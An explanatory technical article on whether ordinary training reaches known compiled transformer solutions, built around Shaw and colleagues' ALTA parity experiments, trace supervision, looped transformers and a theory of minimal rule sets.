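# Whether gradient descent can find known compiled transformer solutions

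## What a compiled solution is and how one tests whether training finds it

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a text or the digits of a sum. Nearly all current language models are transformers. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers (thousands in a toy model, billions in a language model) that scale and combine its inputs. Weights normally come from training, which starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network's answers fit a set of examples. If a task has a known algorithm, as addition does, a person can instead work out weights that carry it out, and the network then solves the task without training.

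A *compiled solution* is a set of weights that a compiler produces from a program. *Hand-set weights* are weights that a person or an AI system works out for one task without a compiler or training. For example, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes language models that read a game's source code, determine what each hidden unit of a small network should compute, and write out the weights. In one such network, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Both kinds count as *known solutions*, and whether ordinary training reaches one varies from task to task. A function is *expressible* in an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it, and *learnable* if a stated training procedure on stated data reaches one of those settings.

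### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in its input. Each vector starts as an entry from the embedding, a table with one vector for each possible token (a symbol or piece of a word), usually added to an entry from a second table for positions. Every later component reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. Researchers call the running totals the residual stream, which serves as the network's memory.

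Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score s(i, j) is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive shares that sum to 1:

share(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

The head takes the average of the values weighted by these shares, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. When one score is far above the rest, the head in effect copies from a single position.

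The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Output weights then write the unit's value back into the residual stream. One round of attention followed by one MLP makes a layer, and after the last layer a final matrix turns each vector into scores for the possible answers. Most transformers have different weights in every layer. If the layers share their weights, the network repeats one step, like the body of a loop in a program. The Universal Transformer shares weights this way and can also run a different number of layers for different inputs.

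Training needs a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the examples. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η sets the step size. Practical optimizers estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples and adapt the step size, but they too rely on slopes near the current weights and have no information about the loss farther away.

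### Three languages for writing weights

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, came first. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed it so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. Elementwise operations change every position by itself, as an MLP does. The operation `select` compares two sequences and returns a grid of true and false values, which plays the part of an attention pattern, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. Two lines reverse a string:

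```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", `flip` pairs the first position with the last, and the output is "yeh". The RASP compiler takes a program like this and works out how many layers and heads a transformer needs and which attention pattern each head should have. It does not produce the weights, a step that Weiss and colleagues describe as "beyond the scope of this work".

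Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied that step. Tracr lists the operations in a RASP program and all the values each variable can take. It then turns elementwise operations into MLP blocks and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, places the blocks in layers so that nothing runs before its inputs are ready, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable. What comes out is a full set of weight matrices for a standard transformer without layer normalization (a rescaling of the vectors that most trained transformers perform). Lindner and colleagues' running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

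```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input embedding, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. For the input "xacx", the answers at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A year later, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) introduced ALTA (A Language for Transformer Analysis). An ALTA program declares a set of variables, a set of attention heads that copy or average variables across positions, and an MLP function, which ALTA stores as a list of if-then *transition rules*. The interpreter runs the program symbolically and can produce an *execution trace*, a record of every variable's value at every step. The compiler turns the program into transformer weights that produce the same outputs as the interpreter, up to numerical approximation. ALTA normally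 compiles to layers that share weights, so its programs can contain loops, which Tracr's cannot. ALTA also avoids the large lookup tables in Tracr's MLP blocks, which store a function of several variables with an entry for every combination of values. Checking whether a five-letter string belongs to a list of 1,000 words would take 26⁵ entries (nearly 12 million) in a full table, but only 1,000 rules in ALTA.

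These tools cover only a small range of possible transformers. Shaw and colleagues note that ALTA has little support for numerical computation and none for probabilistic outputs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that RASP and Tracr assume MLPs with biases, absolute position codes and no normalization, while current language models commonly break all three assumptions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, still use compiled programs as hypotheses about those networks. They also test their tools on compiled networks, because the right explanation is already known. Both uses depend on how closely trained networks resemble compiled ones.

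### One rule, compiled by hand

Shaw and colleagues' parity program, which determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is an example of a compiled solution. Each position has a variable `parity`, which starts as that position's own bit, and a variable `done`, which starts at 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere. In each layer, two attention heads copy the left neighbour's values into `parity_left` and `done_left`. If a position is not done and its left neighbour is, its `parity` becomes 1 if `parity` and `parity_left` differ and 0 if they agree, and its `done` becomes 1. The running answer therefore moves one position to the right per layer. For the input 101, the second position holds 1 after the first layer, and the third holds 0 after the second layer, which is correct because the string has two 1s.

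The compiler stores each variable as a *one-hot* vector, with one coordinate per possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. To copy from its left neighbour, each position uses the one-hot code of that neighbour's index as its query and the code of its own index as its key. With a scaling factor of 100, the matching position scores 100 and every other position scores 0, so after the softmax each non-matching position gets less than 10⁻⁴³ of the attention.

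One of the program's transition rules sets `parity` to 1 if `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1 and `parity` = 0. This rule becomes a single hidden unit. Its incoming weights are 1 for the coordinates named in the conditions and 0 for all others. Its bias is 1 minus the number of conditions, here 1 − 4 = −3. Its activation function is a clipped ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its outgoing weights are −1 for the old value of `parity` and +1 for the new one. The table shows what the unit computes in the first layer at the second position of 101, where all four conditions hold.

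| Coordinate | Value before | Weight into the unit | Weight out of the unit | Value after this unit's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parity` = 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `parity` = 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `done` = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `done` = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

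The weighted sum is 4, and 4 − 3 = 1, so the unit switches on. It subtracts 1 from the coordinate for `parity` = 0 and adds 1 to the coordinate for `parity` = 1, which changes the stored value from 0 to 1. At the third position in the second layer, `parity` is already 1 and the other three conditions hold. The sum is 3, so the unit's value is 3 − 3 = 0 and it writes nothing. When two conditions fail, the sum is 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which the clipping raises to 0.

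A second unit, identical except that it requires `parity` = 1, does switch on at that third position and changes the value to 0. The MLP for parity has seven units. Besides these two, one sets `done` to 1, and four clear the values that the attention heads wrote. These values must be cleared because layers only add to the residual stream, so the next layer's copy would otherwise be added to the old one.

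### What "finding" the solution can mean

Suppose someone trains a transformer of the right size on parity and it does well. Whether it has found the known solution depends on the criterion used. The weakest criterion is that it gives the same answers as the known solution on new inputs from the training distribution. Another is that it gives the same answers on other inputs, usually ones longer than any in the training set. Success on these longer inputs is called *length generalization*. A third is that its internal steps match those of the known algorithm, in which case the trained network is *faithful* to that algorithm.

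A trained network can solve a task accurately without using the compiled program's attention patterns. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of exactly the size that the RASP compiler prescribed for eight tasks, using only inputs and final answers (*end-to-end training*). The best of four runs reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs. In the network that learned to reverse strings, one head did what the program's `flip` does, while the other seemed to compute the string's length differently from the program.

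On sorting, the trained transformers differed further from the RASP program. The RASP solution takes two layers, but transformers with one layer did about as well. They appear to have counted how often each letter occurs and used the counts to produce the sorted string. Counting relies on a small fixed alphabet, whereas the RASP program works with any alphabet, so this difference in internal steps suggests which inputs could lead to different answers.

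Two different programs can give the same output on every possible input, in which case one has to examine a network's internals to tell which program it runs. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, used Tracr to compile two programs that mark each place where a "b" directly follows an "a". One program tests the pair directly, and the other first computes "the previous token is a" and "the current token is b" as separate variables. The two agree at all 98 positions in the task's entire domain, which is the 30 strings of one to four letters made from "a" and "b".

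Researchers who have an execution trace can compare a network's internal values with it directly. They can also use *trace supervision*, which adds the trace to the loss so that the network has to reproduce the intermediate values as well as the answer. Without a trace, they can compare networks with each other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP solutions to the task of checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each solution, all at least 96% accurate, and scored from 0 to 1 how hard it was to tell two solutions apart by their internal vectors. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting against counting scored 0.01, so internal agreement is a matter of degree.

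One can also try to extract a program from the trained weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP-like programs, then deleted every part that made little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this cut the program from more than 16 million lines to three. They counted a decompilation as successful if the shortened program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. On algorithmic tasks, the method worked for the networks that generalized to longer inputs and failed for those that did not. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it worked for 9 of the 14 languages on which the network generalized to longer inputs and for none of the 3 on which it did not. Length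 generalization is therefore decent evidence that a network contains a simple program, but not proof. The networks for the other five languages may compute something more complicated, or the method may have missed a short program.

A fourth requirement, that training end at exactly the compiled weights, would be too strict to be useful, because many different weights compute the same function (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). One can reorder the hidden units of an MLP along with their connections, which gives 5,040 versions for the seven units of the parity program. With an ordinary ReLU, one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it. In an attention head, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix without changing any score. The compiled weights also depend on the compiler's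 conventions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies the ALTA compiler to use one coordinate instead of two for a two-valued variable, so the same program compiles to different weights.

### Four causes of failure

If training misses a known solution, the fault can lie with the architecture, the data, the objective or the optimizer.

The architecture may be unable to express the solution. The parity program above needs one layer fewer than the length of its input, so a ten-layer transformer cannot run it on a 20-bit string, whatever its weights. Another algorithm for parity might still fit, so the claim has to name the solution as well as the task. Missing biases or the wrong kind of position code can also rule out a solution. One can test this by writing the known weights into the architecture used for training. If they work there, the architecture can express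 the solution.

Even then, the training data may not distinguish the solution from other rules. If every training string has at most three 1s, the parity rule "an odd number of 1s" gives the same answers as "exactly one or three 1s" on all the data. One shows that the data are insufficient by giving another rule that fits the training set equally well but gives wrong answers on other inputs.

The training objective may also favor other weights over the known solution, because a solution can have perfect accuracy without having the lowest loss. ALTA's compiled networks, for example, apply a softmax to a one-hot output, so for a yes-or-no answer the scores are 1 and 0, and the correct answer gets a probability of only e/(e + 1), about 0.73. The cross-entropy is then about 0.31, while a network that gives the same answers with larger scores can bring the loss close to zero. Scaling up the final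 matrix easily closes this gap. Other gaps are harder to close, for instance when training penalizes large weights and the known solution relies on factors such as the 100 in the attention head above. To detect this kind of failure, one computes the training loss, including penalties, at the known solution and compares it with the loss at the weights that training reached.

If the known solution has the lower loss, the optimizer has missed a better set of weights. It may have stopped in a *local minimum*, a setting from which every small change raises the loss, or on a stretch with no slope to follow. The rule compiled above has such stretches. When an input breaks two of its four conditions, the unit's sum with the bias added is −1, well inside the range that clipping sets to 0, so slightly changing the incoming weights would have no effect. A short program doesn't guarantee that training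 will find the solution. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats functions with short RASP programs as "easy to represent" for transformers, but *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) warns against concluding that they are easy to learn. According to the 2024 paper, a large transformer with random weights starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations, and gradient descent has little to build on until one of them happens to lower the loss.

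## Parity in ALTA, trained with and without execution traces

Shaw and colleagues chose parity as their main test of whether training reaches a compiled solution. They wrote three ALTA programs for parity, all of which compile to transformers with perfect accuracy. They then trained some transformers on the programs' execution traces and others on final answers only. The programs have different network requirements, so the strings on which a trained network fails are a clue to which program it resembles.

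### Three programs

The parity program described above moves a running answer one position to the right per layer. Shaw and colleagues call it Sequential (Absolute) because its attention heads find the left neighbour by index. A network that runs it needs a separate code for every position.

Sequential (Relative) has the same update rule but finds the neighbour by relative position. Each head can attend only to the position one step to the left, whatever its index. The input begins with an extra START token, which has `parity` = 0 and `done` = 1 from the outset, so the first bit has a finished neighbour to read from. For the input 1, 0, 1, the run takes three layers:

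| | START | First bit (1) | Second bit (0) | Third bit (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0, done | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0, done | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0, done | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0, done | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

In layer 1, the first bit stores 1 because its own 1 differs from START's 0. Layers 2 and 3 then make the two updates that the absolute program makes in layers 1 and 2. Further layers would change nothing, since every position is done. A 40-layer network with shared weights can therefore run this program on any string of up to 40 bits.

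Sum + Modulo needs only one layer. Its single attention head attends equally to START and to every 1 in the string, and averages a variable that is 1 at START and 0 elsewhere. If the string contains k ones, the average is 1/(k + 1). The MLP recovers k from the average and outputs 0 if k is even and 1 if k is odd. For the string 1, 0, 1, the average is 1/3, so k = 2 and the output is 0.

This program's result depends on the number of ones in the string, not on the order of the bits or the string's length. ALTA rounds numerical variables to a fixed list of values, and the MLP needs separate rules for each value, so the number of rules grows with the largest number of ones the program has to handle. The averages also get closer together as the number of ones rises. The average is 1/20 for 19 ones and 1/21 for 20 ones, a difference of about 0.0024.

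### Training on traces

For trace supervision, Shaw and colleagues ran a program in the ALTA interpreter on every training string. At every position and in every layer, they recorded the values of all variables just before and just after the MLP. The compiler's encoding turned each record into a pair of vectors, x (before) and y (after). They then trained an MLP by itself to produce y from x, with squared error as the loss:

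loss(θ) = Σ ‖MLP(x + ε; θ) − y‖²

Here ε is random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise prepares the MLP for small errors in its inputs, which in the finished network come from earlier layers and are never exactly 0 or 1. The compiler supplied all the other weights: the embeddings, the attention heads and the output matrix.

Attention is therefore correct from the start, and the training signal does not pass through it. The MLP also gets the exact input for every step, in an encoding fixed by the compiler, so it does not have to learn which intermediate values are useful, how to represent them or where to fetch them from. The experiment tests whether an MLP can learn one step of a known algorithm from examples of that step, and whether the learned step still works when the finished network repeats it on longer strings. It does not test whether gradient descent could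 find a whole transformer from traces, which is a harder problem.

Even the trained MLPs differ in shape from the compiled ones. For Sequential (Relative), Shaw and colleagues trained two hidden layers of 128 units each, while the compiled MLP has seven units. For the other two programs they used four hidden layers of 4,096 units, after trying various settings to make sure that the MLP could fit the training set. They trained Sum + Modulo for 400,000 steps and the others for 50,000. They also stored the number of ones in Sum + Modulo as a one-hot variable instead of a numerical one, because the MLP learned to map it to the answer more easily.

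Learning one step of Sequential (Relative) is a very small problem because, at every position except START, the MLP needs only four bits: `parity`, `done` and the left neighbour's copies of both. Only 12 of the 16 combinations can occur in a run, since a finished position always has a finished left neighbour. Strings of three bits produce all 12, so a training set with strings of up to 20 bits contains every step that a 40-bit string requires.

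Shaw and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 40, with roughly the same number of strings for each number of ones. Guessing gives about 50%. With traces from any of the three programs, the networks reached 100% on strings of up to 20 bits, but they differed on longer ones:

| Program that supplied the traces | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
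| Sequential (Relative) | 100% | 100% |
| Sum + Modulo | 78% | 50% |
| Sequential (Absolute) | 52% | 51% |

All three MLPs fit their training data, so the failures come from steps that the data do not contain. With Sequential (Absolute), no training pair has a 1 in the coordinate for position 21 or later, so the data do not determine how the MLP should respond to one. With Sum + Modulo, the training data contain no totals above 20. The MLP can still handle a 35-bit string with 12 ones, because it has learned what to do with a total of 12. This accounts for the 78% accuracy if about 56% of the longer strings have at most 20 ones and the MLP is always right on those and right half the time on the rest. Shaw and colleagues had predicted the pattern for all three programs by removing the parts of each program that the training strings never use.

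### Training on answers alone

In the end-to-end experiments, Shaw and colleagues trained whole transformers from random weights. They tested eight configurations, varying the number of layers (8 or 40), whether the layers shared weights, and whether the position codes were relative or absolute. All had vectors of 512 numbers, six attention heads and MLPs with 2,048 hidden units, and were trained for 50,000 steps. Every configuration reached 100% accuracy on strings of up to 20 bits. The table shows the results on longer strings.

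| Positions | Layers | Shared weights | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 8 | No | 60% | 51% |
| Relative | 8 | Yes | 65% | 52% |
| Relative | 40 | No | 55% | 51% |
| Relative | 40 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| Absolute | 8 | No | 49% | 50% |
| Absolute | 8 | Yes | 50% | 52% |
| Absolute | 40 | No | 50% | 51% |
| Absolute | 40 | Yes | 52% | 51% |

The networks with relative positions do somewhat better than guessing on longer strings, and Shaw and colleagues attribute this entirely to strings whose number of ones also occurs in the training set. Past 20 ones, accuracy swings between 0 and 100% as the number of ones rises, because the network gives the same answer to every string with slightly more than 20 ones. If that answer is 1, it is right whenever the number of ones is odd and wrong whenever it is even.

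A network that updates a running answer one bit at a time should not start failing at this point, because the number of ones doesn't change how many steps it takes. Sequential (Relative), for example, takes 30 steps on a 30-bit string whether the string has 10 ones or 25. A network that counts the ones and has learned case by case which counts are odd would start failing once the count exceeded those in the training data. Shaw and colleagues therefore conclude that all their end-to-end networks behave like Sum + Modulo.

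Shaw and colleagues' results support a weaker version of that conclusion. The test strings were the same in both experiments, so about 56% of the longer ones should again have at most 20 ones. The best end-to-end network scored 65% overall and 52% on strings with more than 20 ones, so it must have solved only about 75% of the longer strings with 20 or fewer. The same calculation gives 58% to 67% for the other three networks with relative positions. A network that ran Sum + Modulo would solve nearly all of these strings. Length itself therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, and their breakdown by length also shows accuracy declining as strings grow.

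The four networks with absolute positions have close to 50% accuracy on longer strings in general, so their failure depends on length. Codes for positions 21 to 40 never occurred in training, which could break almost any algorithm, so the results are little evidence of which algorithm the networks had learned.

### Fewer rules or fewer layers?

Many researchers suspect that training has a simplicity bias, a tendency to reach the simplest function that fits the data. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had used the length of a RASP program, and ALTA suggests another measure, the number of transition rules. Sequential (Relative) needs 7 rules to process the training strings, and Sum + Modulo needs 31. A bias towards fewer rules would favour the sequential program, and the trained networks would solve longer strings with any number of ones,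 but none of them do.

Four of the seven sequential rules only clear values that the attention heads wrote. The 31 rules of Sum + Modulo are consistent with a similar split, with 10 rules for the odd totals from 1 to 19 and 21 that clear the average, one for each total from 0 to 20. Without the clearing rules, the sequential program is still shorter, with 3 rules against 10. However, each trained MLP had 2,048 hidden units, many times more than either program needs, so a longer list of rules would have taken up little of the network's capacity.

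Ranking the programs by number of layers reverses the order. Sum + Modulo takes one layer, while Sequential (Relative) takes 20 for a 20-bit string. Shaw and colleagues observe that the networks' behaviour fits the program with the fewest layers, and they report a similar finding on a task that requires translating commands into actions. They present this as a direction for further work.

On parity, only one configuration provides evidence of a preference for fewer layers. The 8-layer networks had too few layers to run the sequential program on strings longer than eight bits. Two of the 40-layer networks had absolute positions. A third had relative positions but separate weights in each layer, and training on strings of up to 20 bits does not require its last 20 layers to learn the update step. Only the network with 40 shared layers and relative positions could have learned the step on short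 strings and reused it on long ones. It scored 54% on longer strings and 48% on those with more than 20 ones.

One can explain that failure without assuming a preference for shallow algorithms, because gradient descent may simply find the counting solution first. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly already gives the MLP the share of ones in the string, and the MLP can then improve its answers case by case. The sequential rule helps on a 20-bit string only once all 20 successive steps work. Shorter strings need fewer steps, but they still pass through every layer of a 40-layer network, so the remaining layers must preserve the answer.

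We also can't tell from the answers what the networks compute. That would require tests such as those in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), which derives the internal patterns a step-by-step algorithm should produce. One test uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a value from a network's internal vectors. If the network runs a sequential algorithm, a probe should find the correct running state at one more position in each successive layer, which in a 20-bit string would be a quarter of the positions after layer 5. Another test is *patching*, in which the researcher replaces an internal vector and checks whether the final answer changes. Once the network has passed a position's running state to the next position, replacing the earlier position's vector in deeper layers should have no effect.

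With Sum + Modulo, by contrast, the final answer would be available at every position after one layer, and no position would hold a running parity. Shaw and colleagues compared only the answers.

### Parity with a different training recipe

All eight end-to-end networks also used a fixed number of layers for every string. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) instead trained looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, as ALTA's shared-weight networks do. For a string of n bits, they applied the block n times and computed the loss only on the answer after the last loop, without supervising the steps in between. Their networks, trained on strings of up to 20 bits, were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40.

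The method uses a sequential solution much like ALTA's. Fan and colleagues show that repeating a short RASP-style step n times solves parity for an n-bit string. The step shifts the input one place to the right and flips the stored answer if the bit that arrives is a 1. During training, the model applies the block three times to a three-bit string and four times to a four-bit string, so the block gets feedback at every number of loops from 1 to 20. This feedback makes up for some of the missing intermediate values.

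The recipe also differs from Shaw and colleagues' in that it uses no position codes, lets each position attend only to earlier ones, adds the original input again at every loop, and starts training on the shortest strings. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the loop count. In Fan and colleagues' own experiments, a baseline with a fixed 20 loops did worse, though it also produced its output differently.

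The loop count also hints at the algorithm, because it gives the number of steps, though not their results. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary end-to-end training would not require it. Still, training without traces or compiled weights can find a parity solution that works at twice the training length. The 40-layer network in ALTA thus failed partly because of its data, since answers on short strings fit both a counting rule and a sequential one. Which rule the network learns then depends on the training setup, so it is hard to argue that training is generally biased toward solutions with few layers.

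These looped networks do not match the compiled program at much greater lengths. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained three parity networks with the same loop schedule on lengths 1 to 20, but fed in the input only at the first loop. On lengths 101 to 500, the networks scored 35%, 44% and 45%. (The score also requires the right padding symbols after the answer, so it can fall below 50%.)

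Part of the trouble was that, as strings grew, the loop at which the right answer appeared drifted away from loop n by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 loops per 100 bits. In one network, a small trained correction between loops reduced the drift and raised accuracy from 45% to 74%, but on strings of 505 to 1,000 bits the same correction lowered accuracy from 48% to 36%. Sequential (Relative) avoids this problem because its `done` variable keeps the answer fixed once the program has found it.

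A looped network that works on longer inputs does not necessarily follow the intended steps. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined networks with Fan and colleagues' design on three other tasks, again trained only on final answers. In one task, the network starts at an entity and follows a list of relations to another. At every loop, the position that gives the answer held the correct current entity, even on inputs longer than any in training. When Liang and colleagues replaced that entity with one from another example, the network applied the next relation to the replacement, which shows that end-to-end training had found a step-by-step algorithm for this task.

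On repeated arithmetic modulo 50, the same design also generalized to longer inputs, but Liang and colleagues could only weakly recover the earlier intermediate values. They attribute this to later steps mapping different values to the same result, so the network does not have to keep those values distinct. Parity does not allow this shortcut, because each bit either keeps or flips the running answer, so two different running answers remain different after the same bit. But the order of the bits does not matter in parity, so a network could still skip the steps by counting the 1s. Determining whether Fan and colleagues' parity networks do this would require examining their internal computations.

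### Supervising the steps without compiled weights

Shaw and colleagues leave one version of trace supervision for future work. It would train the network so that a linear classifier can read each variable's value from the residual stream, without fixing how the network stores that value. All the weights, including attention, would start from random values, so the experiment would test whether traces are enough to find the whole network.

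Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, come closest to carrying this out. Their task is arithmetic modulo 23 on a graph, in which some nodes have given values and every other node combines the values of earlier nodes. The intended algorithm computes one more level of the graph in each loop. A single linear readout W, the same for all loops, predicts every node's value from its internal vector, and the loss adds up the errors for all nodes that the algorithm should have reached by then:

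loss = Σₜ Σᵢ [depth of node i ≤ t] · ℓ(W Eᵢ(t), value of node i)

Here Eᵢ(t) is the vector for node i after loop t, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. No compiler supplies any weights. Altabaa and colleagues trained on graphs with up to 32 nodes and counted a graph as solved only if every value was right.

Networks trained end-to-end failed beyond small graphs, even within the training range. Writing out the steps as text (*chain of thought*) gave nearly perfect results up to 32 nodes and some success up to about 40. Supervising the internal vectors worked better, but accuracy still declined slowly as graphs grew. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that build up from loop to loop. To counter it, they rounded each vector to discrete symbols after every loop and corrupted some values during training so that the network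 learned to correct mistakes. With both changes, the network was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 128 nodes.

A whole transformer, including its attention, can thus learn an algorithm from traces, although traces alone were not enough for reliable results at four times the training size. In ALTA's experiment, the compiled encoding kept values close to 0 and 1, and the attention heads needed no training.

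Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision more directly. They trained five pairs of looped networks to follow eight links in a graph in eight loops. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights, inputs and number of updates. One had a loss on its final answer only, and the other had an additional loss on the correct node after each loop. In a ninth loop, the networks with stepwise supervision moved on by one link, while the others stayed at the answer. Related networks without stepwise supervision advanced two links per loop on some walks. Supervising the steps therefore changed which algorithm the networks learned.

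*ORION* (2026) trains five readouts to decode a simulator's exact state from a transformer's internal vector at every step, and adds their losses to the usual language-modelling loss. None of these experiments teaches a network parity from its running values. The closest result for parity is theoretical. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2025) study a one-layer transformer that must learn the parity of k unknown bits of its input. They prove that, without intermediate supervision, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs a substantial number of iterations, whereas a network that generates the intermediate states can learn the task efficiently. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right bits, a problem ALTA's task doesn't have because it uses every bit.

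For parity in ALTA, one could add a linear readout to the network with 40 shared layers and relative positions, and train it on the traces of Sequential (Relative). A second stage could follow *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), which first supervises every loop of a language model on the correct intermediate value, then trains on final answers alone to test whether the steps persist. If the parity network kept its sequential steps in that second stage, the earlier failure would have been in finding the solution. If it reverted to counting, training on final answers would favour counting even from a sequential starting point.

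## When the training data determine the compiled program

Two of the three networks trained on traces failed on longer strings because their training data lacked some of the steps those strings require. Shaw and colleagues support their prediction of these failures with a theory in which the key condition is whether the training inputs use every part of the program.

### Minimal rule sets

Running an ALTA program on every training string produces a set of MLP inputs, which are the variable values at each position and layer. The program's transition rules are a *minimal rule set* for these inputs if deleting any rule, or any single condition of a rule, would change the MLP's output on at least one of them. The rules are not minimal if one of them never fires in training or has a condition that makes no difference on the training inputs.

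The theory concerns an MLP of the compiled shape, with one hidden unit per rule, and the following objective:

L(θ) = Σₙ ‖MLP(xₙ; θ) − yₙ‖₁ + α Σ |w|

The first sum is the reconstruction loss, which adds up the absolute differences between the MLP's output for each input xₙ and the output yₙ that the program prescribes. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all weights and biases. The coefficient α sets the strength of this penalty. The reconstruction loss is zero at the compiled weights.

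A setting of the weights is a *strict coordinate-wise local minimum* if slightly changing any one weight, with all others held fixed, raises the objective. Shaw and colleagues state two theorems:

- If the rule set is not minimal for the training inputs, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local minimum of L.
- If the rule set is minimal and α is below 1, they are.

The parity rule compiled earlier shows why minimality fixes the weights. Its hidden unit has four incoming weights of 1, a bias of −3, and outgoing weights of −1 and +1. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers by a small amount e.

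| Number changed | Direction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | Either | The output is off by e whenever the rule fires |
| Bias | Down | The unit's value is 1 − e instead of 1 when the rule fires |
| Bias | Up | The unit's value is e instead of 0 when exactly one condition fails |
| Incoming weight of 1 | Down | The unit's value is 1 − e instead of 1 when the rule fires |
| Incoming weight of 1 | Up | The penalty rises by αe |
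| Any weight of 0 | Either | The penalty rises by αe |

In the first four rows, the reconstruction loss rises by at least e if the training inputs include a case of the kind described. The penalty can fall by at most αe, so the objective always rises when α is below 1. The necessary cases exist because the program is minimal. Every rule fires on some input, since otherwise one could delete the rule, and some input breaks exactly one of its conditions, since otherwise one could delete a condition.

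If a rule never fires on the training data, its unit stays at 0 and its outgoing weights affect the penalty but not the reconstruction loss. Moving such a weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the objective by 0.1α, and so does each further step of 0.1 towards zero.

The theorem about non-minimal rule sets holds for rules that never fire, but not in general for superfluous conditions, the other way to violate minimality. The incoming weight for a superfluous condition affects the reconstruction loss whenever the rule fires, because lowering the weight to 0.99 also lowers the unit's value to 0.99. Shaw and colleagues' proof assumes that this weight has no effect. If each rule fires on some input and some input breaks exactly one of its conditions, the argument in the table still holds with a superfluous condition.

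### Predicting the parity results

Sum + Modulo is the clearest example. The theorems cover only one-hot variables, so this example uses the version that stores the number of ones as a one-hot variable. One of its rules sets `parity` to 1 if the total is 21 and `parity` is 0. In a training set with at most 20 ones per string, this rule never fires, so its outgoing weights can drift to zero without increasing the training loss. After that, `parity` keeps its initial value of 0 for a string with 21 ones, and the answer is wrong. It also stays at 0 for a string with 22 ones, where 0 happens to be correct.

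To get the minimal version of a whole program, Shaw and colleagues run it on the training set and delete every rule that never fires. They also replace the initial values for unseen tokens and positions with defaults. They do not look for superfluous conditions, so the gap in the proof does not affect their predictions. One can then run the minimal program on the test set without choosing an architecture or an optimizer.

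This pruning removes the rules for totals above 20 from Sum + Modulo and the codes for positions past 20 from Sequential (Absolute). Sequential (Relative) keeps everything it needs for longer strings. The three pruned programs therefore succeed and fail on the same kinds of strings as the networks trained on traces.

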